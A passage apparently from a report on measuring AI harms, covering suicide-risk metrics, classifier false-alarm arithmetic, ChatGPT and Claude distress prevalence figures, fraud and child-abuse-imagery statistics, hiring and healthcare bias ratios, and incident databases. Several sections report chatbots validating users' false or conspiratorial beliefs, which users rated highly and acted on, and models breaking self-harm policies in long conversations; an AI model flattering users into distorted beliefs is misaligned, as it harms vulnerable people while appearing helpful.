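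The researchers also need an instrument, such as a questionnaire, interview or test, to take the measurement. For suicide risk, clinicians often use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, singles out this scale and describes suicidal risk as a range, from wishing to be dead without meaning to act, through active thoughts, planning, intent and preparation, to an attempt. People move along this range in both directions, sometimes within one conversation, so researchers will get different answers if they ask about today than if they ask about the worst day of the past month.

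A cut-off turns the reading into a yes or a no. Suppose that, of 10,000 users, 300 have only passive suicidal thoughts, 60 have made a plan and 5 attempt suicide during the study. Counting from passive thoughts upwards gives 365 cases, counting from planning upwards gives 65, and counting only attempts gives 5. The lowest cut-off counts a passive thought the same as an attempt, while the highest leaves so few cases that one more attempt would raise the rate by a fifth. Researchers can publish all three totals, but they should choose the main one before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever has the most convenient trend.

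After that they have to check that the metric is valid for its intended use. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. By that estimate, the label "high risk" is wrong about 96 times in 100 as a forecast of death, though it may still accurately describe someone's present state. A chatbot study that uses the label can report people in crisis but shouldn't present them as expected deaths.

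An instrument is reliable when two people who apply it to the same case get the same answer. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged whether the model's replies were desirable agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. Two raters who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so this is about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. These figures don't measure how well the clinicians would agree about which users were ill.

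### What each source of data misses

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), neither her parents nor her best friend knew how bad things had become, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal, though she had told ChatGPT. Months after her death, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of the conversations on Rottenberg's laptop.

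Clinical scales and diagnoses describe a person's condition most carefully, but they depend on the person seeing a clinician and being frank. Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, write that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Interviews are also expensive, so studies that rely on them tend to be small. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI* reports that even among AI tools built for mental health, many lack validated outcomes and representative samples.

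Surveys reach people who never see a clinician, but they miss those who have died. Some measure only exposure, such as one cited by NPR in which three in ten adults said they used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. A survey can also ask whether a chatbot made someone feel worse, but the answer is only useful if people can tell. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found signs that some users had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement. Users gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a satisfaction survey would have counted them as successes.

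Health records can cover a whole population and include serious events such as hospital admissions, self-harm and changes of medication. They leave out people who don't seek treatment, and doctors have little reason to write down which chatbot a patient uses. In a case like Rottenberg's, a death certificate would record the suicide but not the conversations with a chatbot.

Of these sources, only automated reading of conversations would have found her messages while she was still alive. A company can run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over millions of chats for less than the cost of a few hundred interviews. But the record stops when the user closes the app, so the company doesn't see whether she slept, what she told her therapist, or whether she is alive a week later.

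### What the companies have counted

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of several kinds of distress and had outside experts review its definitions. It used the guides to estimate how common those signs were in real ChatGPT traffic in October 2025. Sharma and colleagues, a team of two Anthropic researchers and two outside researchers, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

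| Product | What the classifiers looked for | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users active in a week |
| ChatGPT | Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
| ChatGPT | Possibly heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
| Claude | User in acute crisis or otherwise severely vulnerable | about 0.3% | Conversations |
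| Claude | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Claude | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality | 0.048% | Conversations |
| Claude | Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | Conversations |

The rows for the two products aren't comparable, because ChatGPT's count users and the other product's count conversations. If each user had 20 conversations in a week and at most one of them was bad, 0.076% of conversations would amount to 1.5% of users. Adding the ChatGPT rows would also count some people more than once, since one person can show signs of several kinds of distress.

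OpenAI called its figures initial estimates that might change materially, and there seems to have been no public update since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), from May, contain no new estimate. In August, NPR was still multiplying the 2025 percentage by 900 million weekly users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts weekly users above one billion, which would raise the result to 1.5 million. The extra 150,000 people would come entirely from user growth, because nobody has published a new measurement of how many users are in distress.

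In 2026, OpenAI and others have mostly added tests of chatbots. MentalHealthBench consists of 1,215 synthetic conversations, and Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* notes that the benchmark's mix of topics doesn't reflect how often they come up in ChatGPT. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It found that newer models respond much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle when the subject comes up in role-play or creative writing. This finding is useful, but it doesn't measure harm to people because the users were simulated.

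The Anthropic study comes closer to measuring outcomes. Sharma and colleagues call a person "disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, or their judgements or actions don't fit their own values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation in which a chatbot confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them would count as severe.

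For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Opus then looked for evidence that the harm had happened. Some users had sent messages Claude wrote for them and came back to say "it wasn't me". Others had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs Claude had endorsed, and most of these users still held the beliefs. The evidence for these outcomes in people's lives is what users typed.

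### A sign of distress is not yet an injury

Four people could send a chatbot the same sentence about wanting to die. One is writing a novel, another is training to answer calls on a crisis line, and the third has had depression for ten years. The fourth was well in spring and became suicidal over two months of conversations with the chatbot. A classifier given only the sentence would label all four the same way, but only the fourth person may have been harmed by AI, and establishing that would require more evidence.

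More context would help the classifier rule out the novelist and the crisis-line trainee, but it might not separate the other two, because people in very different states of mind can write in similar ways. Morrin and colleagues argue that researchers can't reliably infer someone's mental state from a transcript alone and have to follow the person as well.

The figures should also be compared with a background rate, since some people in any population are suicidal, with or without chatbots. Large American surveys find that roughly 5% of adults seriously consider suicide at some point in a year. That rate isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%, which covers a single week. If each of those adults had such thoughts in only one week of the year, about 0.1% of all adults would have them in any given week. If they had them in ten weeks, it would be nearly 1%.

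OpenAI's figure falls inside this range, but the two measure different things. OpenAI looked for signs of suicidal planning or intent, which are rarer than suicidal thoughts, and could detect them only in people who told ChatGPT. If 0.3% of users were planning suicide in a given week and half of them mentioned it, the figure would be 0.15%. It would be the same if 0.15% were planning suicide and all of them mentioned it. The published percentage therefore can't show whether ChatGPT's users are more or less suicidal than other people, let alone whether using ChatGPT affected them.

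### How classifier errors move the estimate

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it doesn't flag. When a condition is rare, even a classifier with excellent specificity produces many false alarms.

If 1,500 of a million users (0.15%) are actually showing signs of suicidal planning, a classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. With 99.9% specificity, it also flags 0.1% of the other 998,500 users, or about 999 people. Only 57% of the 2,349 people it flags are true cases, a percentage called the classifier's precision. The classifier flags 0.235% of all users, which is more than 50% higher than the true rate of 0.15%.

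Small changes in specificity have large effects:

| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Flagged share of users | Flagged users who are true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 1,350 | 100 | 0.145% | 93% |
| 99.95% | 1,350 | 499 | 0.185% | 73% |
| 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 0.235% | 57% |
| 99.8% | 1,350 | 1,997 | 0.335% | 40% |
| 99.5% | 1,350 | 4,993 | 0.634% | 21% |

Sensitivity affects the flagged share much less. If it fell from 90% to 80% at 99.9% specificity, the share would drop only from 0.235% to 0.22%, but another 150 people in trouble would go unnoticed.

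Anyone who knows the classifier's sensitivity and false-alarm rate can calculate the true share of suicidal users from the share it flags. The true share equals the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. If 0.15% were the raw flagged share, with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity (a 0.1% false-alarm rate), the true share would be 0.05 divided by 89.9, or about 0.056%. At 99.85% specificity, the classifier would flag 0.15% of users even if none of them were suicidal.

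In a footnote on this problem, OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. But OpenAI doesn't give its false positive or false negative rate in the post, or say whether it corrected its percentages for these errors. So outsiders can't tell how far the true figure might be from 0.15%.

The same arithmetic applies to the Anthropic study, where a false-alarm rate of one in 2,000 conversations would be enough to produce the whole 0.048%. The published margin of error, from 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for harm that actually happened are probably lower bounds, because many users who regret following Claude's advice never come back to tell it. This is a good reason to expect missed cases, but the figures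 could also include false alarms. The team acknowledges that the classifiers make mistakes and that the results should not be read as precise.

The study's main accuracy figure doesn't help much here. Opus came within one level of the human severity rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A program that always answered "mild" would come within one level on every conversation except the severe ones, which matter most.

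To be 95% confident that a classifier's specificity is at least 99.9%, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 conversations that contain no sign of crisis and find that the classifier flagged none of them. Validation samples are often small and contain a far higher share of true cases than real traffic does. For example, *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) reports 98% sensitivity and 100% specificity for picking out mental health conversations from a benchmark, and its figures imply that about half the conversations in the check were true cases. Such a check is adequate for sorting a benchmark, but a perfect score on 100 negatives is compatible with a false-alarm rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber true cases of a condition that affects 0.15% of users.

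Human review can remove many false alarms. For example, trained people check what the automated system flagged before ChatGPT alerts a user's trusted contact. Missed cases are harder to find because they are among the users the system didn't flag. In the example with a million users, reviewers would have to examine about 6,650 unflagged people to find one of the 150 missed cases.

Changing the classifier can also change the measured rate of harm when the actual rate hasn't changed. If a company raised its classifier's specificity from 99.9% to 99.95%, the flagged share would fall by a fifth even if the number of suicidal users stayed the same. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. To keep a usable trend, a company could run the old and new classifiers on the same sample of conversations whenever it switches and publish both results.

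### Harms that no single message shows

Some harms build up over weeks even though every chatbot reply looks acceptable. Morrin and colleagues list compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a gradual narrowing of attention around the chatbot. Chatbot tests are poorly suited to finding these harms because many of the newer tests last five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

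A model can also score well on longer tests and still harm users. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. At that rate, a conversation with 300 replies would contain three violations on average. A user could also lose a night's sleep to a conversation that long, even if every reply followed the policy.

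Each slow harm needs its own measure. For dependence, what happens when the chatbot is unavailable is more informative than hours of use, because a translator may use a chatbot all day and forget about it at the weekend. In Sharma and colleagues' scheme, severe dependence means the user can't function without the chatbot. Some users they placed in the most dependent groups asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

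Sleep diaries and wrist sensors measure sleep better than the times of messages do. A user who sends a message at 3 a.m. may be a nurse on a night shift, and one who stops typing at midnight may lie awake until four. To measure social withdrawal, researchers can ask users how many people they spoke to in the past week and whether that was fewer than they wanted.

Measuring lost skill requires testing people without the chatbot, and there is some disagreement about when the loss counts as harm. Sharma and colleagues consider it disempowering only if the skill was essential to seeing the world accurately or acting on one's values. In their example, a person who has GPS is not disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. By that reasoning, a nurse who forgets how to calculate a dose has lost nothing important as long as the software works. But she may need that skill to treat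 patients safely during a power cut, so a harm count should at least include the loss of skills that people need when the system fails.

This requires measuring the same people repeatedly, preferably from before they became heavy users, because snapshots of different people can mislead. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over that time. Part of the rise came with a shift towards riskier subjects, such as relationships, but the share rose within those subjects too. The team couldn't tell whether users had become more vulnerable, had become more willing to talk about their vulnerability, or were different people from those who gave ratings a year earlier.

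A study that follows the same people over time can miss harm if the people who are harmed drop out. Suppose 1,000 new users sleep seven hours a night on average. A year later, 900 of them still do, but the other 100 average five hours and have stopped answering the researchers. The researchers would calculate an unchanged average of seven hours, although the average for all 1,000 has fallen to 6.8 and a tenth of them are seriously short of sleep. Researchers therefore need to find out why people drop out, or use another source, such as health records, that still covers them after they leave.

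The chatbot also changes during the study. Stanford HAI notes that companies update general-purpose models so quickly that safety findings soon go out of date. A two-year study of dependence may cover several models, so researchers have to record which one each person used and when.

Morrin and colleagues propose combining short-term and long-term measurements. After a conversation, participants would report how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are and how much they want to keep chatting. Researchers would then track participants' sleep that night and their behaviour afterwards. For serious episodes, clinicians would file brief reports, patients could donate their transcripts, and researchers would ideally link these to health records, with consent and strict limits on access.

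A linked record might show that a woman's late-night messages to the chatbot doubled in March, that she was sleeping five hours a night by April, and that her doctor changed her medication in May. None of the four sources alone would have shown that sequence. Researchers would still need to compare her with similar people who didn't use the chatbot to find out whether the chatbot contributed, since people also use their phones at night because they can't sleep.

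## Measuring harm to groups and to society

Some harms can be measured only with figures for groups or whole populations. A health record linked to chat transcripts can show what happened to one person, but not whether a hiring tool rejects women more often than men or whether voters have stopped believing genuine recordings. The quality of group and population figures varies widely between fraud, sexual imagery, unequal treatment and damage to what people know and trust.

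### Fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 "AI Related" complaints, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of the million complaints the center received in 2025 and 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses.

A complaint gets this label if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", whether or not anyone has established that the criminal used AI. Suppose a scammer uses AI to clone a man's voice and his mother sends money. If she thinks it was a skilled impersonator and never mentions AI, her complaint doesn't get the label. Another victim sends money to a fake company that promises profits from an "AI trading robot". His complaint gets the label even if the robot never existed and the criminals wrote every message themselves.

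Most of the AI-marked losses, $632 million, came from investment scams. All investment scams cost victims $8.6 billion, and the FBI concludes from the difference that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The FBI may be right, but the difference would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI. Victims whose investment complaints were AI-marked also reported larger losses, about $145,000 on average against $117,000 for the others. Perhaps AI helps scammers take more, or perhaps people who lose more write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

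The label is even less reliable for tracking a trend. If 10,000 people a year lose money to cloned voices and 10% of them mention AI, the count is 1,000. After a few months of news stories about voice cloning, 20% might mention it, and the count would double even if the number of victims stayed the same. If the clones then became so convincing that only 5% of victims suspected AI, the count would fall to 500.

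Total fraud losses don't depend on whether cases are labelled as involving AI, but they can't show how much AI contributed. Reported losses are also probably a fraction of the real ones because so much fraud goes unreported, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

Analysts could estimate AI's share better by examining a random sample of complaints. If they checked the messages and recordings behind 1,000 complaints and found good evidence of AI in 150, they could put the share at 15%, give or take about two percentage points. They would still miss AI-written text that looks like any other text, but the result wouldn't depend on what each victim noticed.

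### Sexual imagery

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, to which US companies must by law report suspected child sexual abuse material. NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

About three quarters of the increase since 2024 came from one company, Amazon AI Services. It sent more than 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports after scanning its AI training data, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. In 2024, Amazon and all its subsidiaries made only 64,195 reports of any kind, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

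Amazon's software compared files with a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images that experts have already identified as abuse. A match therefore indicates an old photograph of a real child, not a new AI-generated image. Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set the software to accept loose matches, which produced a high percentage of false positives, so many of the files probably weren't abuse images.

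Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* attributes part of the confusion to the form for reporting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which has a single box labelled "Generative AI". A company might tick it for a new AI-made image, a user's written request for one, or an old photograph in a training set. The total therefore measures how often companies tick the box, which depends heavily on how much they scan. A rise can be good news, since a company that finds abuse images in its training data can remove them before a model learns from them. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports Amazon's statement that it isn't aware of any case of its models generating such material, though outsiders have only the company's word for this.

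NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the reports that didn't come from Amazon:

| What the report concerned | Number, at least |
|---|---|
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without written prompts | 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from uploaded images and written prompts | 30,000 |
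| Abuse material in AI training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

Only the row with 7,000 reports matches what most people mean by "AI-generated abuse images", and it is less than 0.5% of the 1.5 million. Adding reports about users who altered files or tried to generate them gives 182,000. That is far more than the 67,000 reports of every kind in 2024, so abuse with AI tools may well have grown. To measure any growth, researchers would need the same breakdown for 2024, with Amazon's reports also removed. NCMEC says Amazon's reporting improved in early 2026. If Amazon now tightens its matching, the total could drop by a million without any change in what happens to children.

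The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, has a smaller count, but a more careful one because its analysts assess each image. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded in 2025, about 1%, were made by AI. Even in IWF's data, the trend depends on the unit counted. The figures below come from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) and *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 2024 figures marked "about" are calculated from the published 14% rise.

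| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that contained realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | up 26,385% |
| AI images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| AI still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | down about 35% |

A campaigner could honestly quote the second row and an AI company the fourth. The choice of comparison also affects the newest figure. Analysts found 6,310 AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, roughly 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The rise looks so steep partly because 2025 was a low year for still images.

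None of these units corresponds to an individual child. The IWF warns that some children appear repeatedly and that creators often make large sets of images of the same child. It also explains that its analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they already know the victim. More realistic images could therefore lower the count, just as better voice clones could lower the fraud figures.

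The closest thing to an outcome metric comes from Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. In 2025, it received 397 reports that included images the child believed someone had faked. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives a figure of 420 for the first six months of 2026. In 268 of those, analysts confirmed that the images met the legal threshold for abuse material, up from 221 in all of 2025. All 420 reports came from young people who wanted help, which is not true of Amazon's 1.1 million. However, the child judges whether an image was faked, and the category includes ordinary photo editing. The count will also rise as more children hear of the service, and it leaves out those who are too ashamed to ask for help or don't know the images exist.

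Neither organisation counts adult victims, so the best figure for adults is still the 2.2% from the ten-country survey described earlier. Repeating the survey every year with the same questions, and asking separately about AI-made images, would give a trend that doesn't depend on how hard companies look for the images.

### Unequal treatment

The simplest indicator of unequal treatment is the selection-rate ratio. It is the share of one group that gets something desirable, such as a job interview, divided by the share of the most favoured group that gets it. If a hiring tool selects 30 of 100 Black applicants and 45 of 100 White applicants, the ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.45, or 0.67. Under the American four-fifths guideline, the 80% rule applied to bank loans earlier, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The tool would have had to select 36 Black applicants to reach 0.8.

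With only 200 applicants, chance could explain some of the gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.96, so the tool's long-run ratio might be above 0.8. If the tool had selected 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 450 of 1,000 from the other, the interval would be about 0.59 to 0.75, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

The ratio also ignores how qualified the applicants are, and an employer can improve it without helping anyone, by selecting fewer White applicants. If the tool picked 30 Black and 37 White applicants, it would pass with a ratio of 0.81, but no more Black applicants would get interviews. The result also depends on which stage of hiring is measured. Three rounds of screening with a ratio of 0.85 each would all pass, but the combined ratio would be 0.61.

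No authority collects these ratios for the United States as a whole. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. Santoro notes that nobody knows how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes, because employers don't have to disclose it, vendors don't report it and no regulator tracks it at scale.

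Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish audits with ratios of this kind. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers have a lot of discretion over whether the law covers their tool, so a missing audit could mean that the tool is exempt, that the employer ignored the law or that it withheld an unfavorable ratio.

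A selection rate is simple to calculate once someone has the data, but in medicine it can be harder to decide what equal treatment would look like. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) showed this by examining software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores were automatically considered for a programme with more support from nurses and doctors.

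The researchers had the scores and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital. At the score that triggered automatic consideration, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been equally sick.

The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost rather than how ill the patient would be. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The software treated this lower spending as a sign of better health. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the problem. As a proxy for illness, spending had lower construct validity for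 Black patients.

The researchers estimated that Black patients made up 17.7% of those the software selected automatically, but would have made up 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify. When they and the manufacturer changed the software to predict a mix of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

Regulators have not turned this kind of check into routine statistics. Santoro describes the current federal rules on AI in American healthcare as disclosure rules that require organisations to describe their training data and how they manage bias. As of April 2026, the government was proposing to withdraw part of them. No major regulator has a method for turning adverse events into a rate per AI-assisted decision. Santoro wants any such rate broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of treatment from the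 start. Until somebody does this, there is no national figure for unequal treatment by medical AI, and the best evidence comes from researchers who can get a hospital's records.

### The information environment

The harm done by convincing AI fakes online depends on more than how many there are. A fake video causes harm only if someone sees it, believes it and then thinks or acts differently because of it, and most fakes may go largely unseen. A million videos with ten views each get 10 million views in total, fewer than a single video that 50 million people watch.

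Measuring how many people see false content is better than measuring how much is produced, but it doesn't show whether they believe it. Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues (2023) compared Americans' exposure to Russian propaganda accounts on Twitter during the 2016 election with changes in their opinions. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that most of it reached people who already strongly identified as Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The study shows that a large volume of content can reach people without measurably changing their minds. It doesn't prove that AI fakes are harmless, because the propaganda came from people rather than AI, and personalised chatbots might persuade better than tweets.

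Exposure to AI fakes is also hard to measure. In surveys, people can report only the fakes they recognised, and detection software is unreliable in real use. There is also no agreed denominator. Santoro lists the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them and the number of situations in which they could do harm as possible choices, and each would give a different trend.

False beliefs can spread without any fake content. In July 2025, the New York Times reported NCMEC's count of 485,000 reports for the first half of that year under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, but 380,000 of those reports were Amazon's matches to known photographs. Pfefferkorn recounts that the misunderstanding lasted about six months and that a press release for a Senate bill repeated it. Counting synthetic media would not have detected this misunderstanding, because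 it came from a real newspaper reporting a real number.

Surveys of trust and belief measure the harm more directly. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 40% of people across 48 countries and territories trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years. The survey is large and regular, but its main flaw is that a change in trust could be good or bad. For example, trust falls for a good reason when readers notice that a newspaper has started printing AI-written nonsense.

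Asking people about specific claims avoids this problem, as long as some of the claims are true. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which offenders claim that genuine evidence of abuse was made by an AI. Widespread awareness of fakes makes this defence easier to believe. Suppose people accept 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones in one year, then 50% and 20% the next. Belief in false claims has fallen by a third, but the gap between the two figures has shrunk from 40 points to 30, so people have become worse at telling true from false.

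This gap is probably the best of the four indicators, although researchers would have to choose new claims every year without making the quiz easier or harder. They haven't agreed on a standard set of questions, so there is no established figure to track.

### What averages hide

Average losses can hide severe harm to a few people. Imagine two towns with 100,000 people each, where AI scams cost the average resident £10 a year. In the first, everybody loses £10. In the second, 100 pensioners lose £10,000 each and some can no longer pay for heating, while nobody else loses anything.

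Fraud losses fall unevenly. In the FBI data, people aged 60 and over made 14% of the complaints marked as involving AI but reported 39% of the losses, or about $112,000 per complaint. Across all online crime, victims in this age group lost an average of $38,500, and 12,444 of them lost more than $100,000 each.

In the same table, complainants aged 17 or under filed 355 AI-marked complaints but reported losses of only $126,391, about 0.014% of the total. A teenager blackmailed with a fake nude picture may lose $50, or nothing, and still be in more danger than an investor who lost $5,000. Money lost is therefore a very poor measure of harm from extortion, though it is a reasonable one for investment fraud. Averages can also hide a difference between the sexes. Girls appear in 97% of the AI-made abuse images that the IWF found in 2025.

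The FBI publishes its figures by age and state but not by income, so readers can't tell how many victims were poor. A $1,000 loss that only annoys one family can cause another to miss a rent payment. Asking complainants whether the loss had left them unable to pay for housing, food or medicine would help identify the victims who suffered most.

Breaking results down by one characteristic at a time isn't always enough either. In this example, a hiring tool considers 100 applicants from each of four groups:

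| Group | Selected out of 100 |
|---|---|
| White women | 50 |
| Black men | 46 |
| White men | 42 |
| Black women | 34 |

The tool selects 42% of women and 44% of men, a ratio of 0.95. It selects 40% of Black applicants and 46% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.87. Both ratios pass the four-fifths guideline. But the tool selects Black women at 0.68 times the rate of White women, which fails it, and this gap doesn't show up when applicants are compared only by sex or only by race.

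Smaller groups give noisier figures, and a table that divides people by age, race, sex, income and town may have only three people in a cell, so their neighbours could identify them. A workable compromise is to publish the overall rate, the rate for the worst-affected group large enough to measure, and the number of people harmed beyond a fixed level of severity. The people who compile the figures should choose the groups in advance, because if there are enough groups, one will look bad by chance.

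### Weakened institutions

Some systemic harms don't have even a flawed indicator that most experts accept. To test a claim that AI is weakening democracy, for example, researchers could count election turnout, but turnout can rise because people are more engaged or because they are more afraid of the other side. Researchers therefore often ask experts to rate each country on features such as the fairness of its elections and the freedom of its press.

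The choice between these methods can change the answer. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) found that expert ratings suggested a global decline in democracy, while more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little evidence of one. The experts may have become more pessimistic, or governments may have found ways to weaken democracy that don't show up in election results. If political scientists can't agree on whether democracy has declined, nobody can calculate how much of the decline AI caused.

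Narrower questions are easier to answer well. The city council that stopped reading its post, for example, could publish the share of letters that staff read and how long residents wait for a reply. If the share fell from 90% to 20%, residents would be worse off, whatever their politics. These figures can't be combined into a measure of a democracy's health, but a council could collect them next month.

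### How well the practical objection holds up

Fearnley and colleagues argue that safety engineers should leave systemic harm out of their assessments because they can't identify, analyse or evaluate its risk. The four indicators provide a way to test this claim.

Fraud and sexual imagery mostly have identifiable victims, so the objection doesn't apply to them. Official figures on both are still poor, which suggests that systemic harms aren't the only ones that are hard to measure.

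The objection is weakest for unequal treatment. The York team gives racial bias in access to healthcare as an example of systemic harm, yet Obermeyer and colleagues identified the bias, traced it to the use of spending as a proxy and measured how much a different design would reduce it. For hiring, the four-fifths guideline gives a rough criterion for judging the result. The York team could fairly reply that the study needed years of hospital records and that it covered one decision at one hospital, not the overall effect on Black Americans' health. But a manufacturer could run much the same check on old records and fix any bias it finds before selling the software.

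The objection is largely right about the information environment. An engineer can count how often a model writes something false, but can't tell from that how many people will believe it or whether they will trust a genuine recording next year. Surveys can track those outcomes after release, which is too late to help an engineer decide whether to approve the model.

Engineers faced a similar problem when they added environmental damage to safety assessments, which Fearnley and colleagues cite as a precedent for adding psychological harm. Pollution also does its damage slowly and indirectly, and its effects depend on politics and the economy. An engineer can limit the sulphur that leaves a chimney without predicting a city's asthma rate, because other researchers have established that sulphur pollution damages lungs. A hiring tool can be held to a similar limit on its selection-rate ratio.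 A limit for harm to public beliefs would require a feature of a model's output that reliably predicts what people go on to believe, and the number of fakes does not reliably predict that.

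## Collecting incident reports and turning counts into rates

For many harms, there are no surveys or medical records, and the only evidence is a list of reported incidents. A list can show that a harm happens, but working out how often also requires knowing how much people use the AI systems involved and how many incidents go unnoticed or unreported.

### Lists made from the news

Anyone can send news coverage to the AI Incident Database, and its editors merge all reports about the same event into a single entry. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents in the database as of October 2025, drawn from 5,300 reports. Reported incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and by October 2025 that year's total had passed the total for 2024, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). Daniel Atherton,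 one of the database's editors, told Booth that part of the rise comes from closer press attention. He also thinks news stories cover only a fraction of the harm people experience.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automatically collects incident reports from the news. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then picks out events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or could have done so (hazards). The OECD warns that these are probably only some of the cases, and it plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and submissions from the public.

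*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall while the harm stays the same. If privacy stories hold steady at 30 a month and child safety stories rise from 10 to 70, privacy's share of the two themes' combined coverage falls from 75% to 30%.

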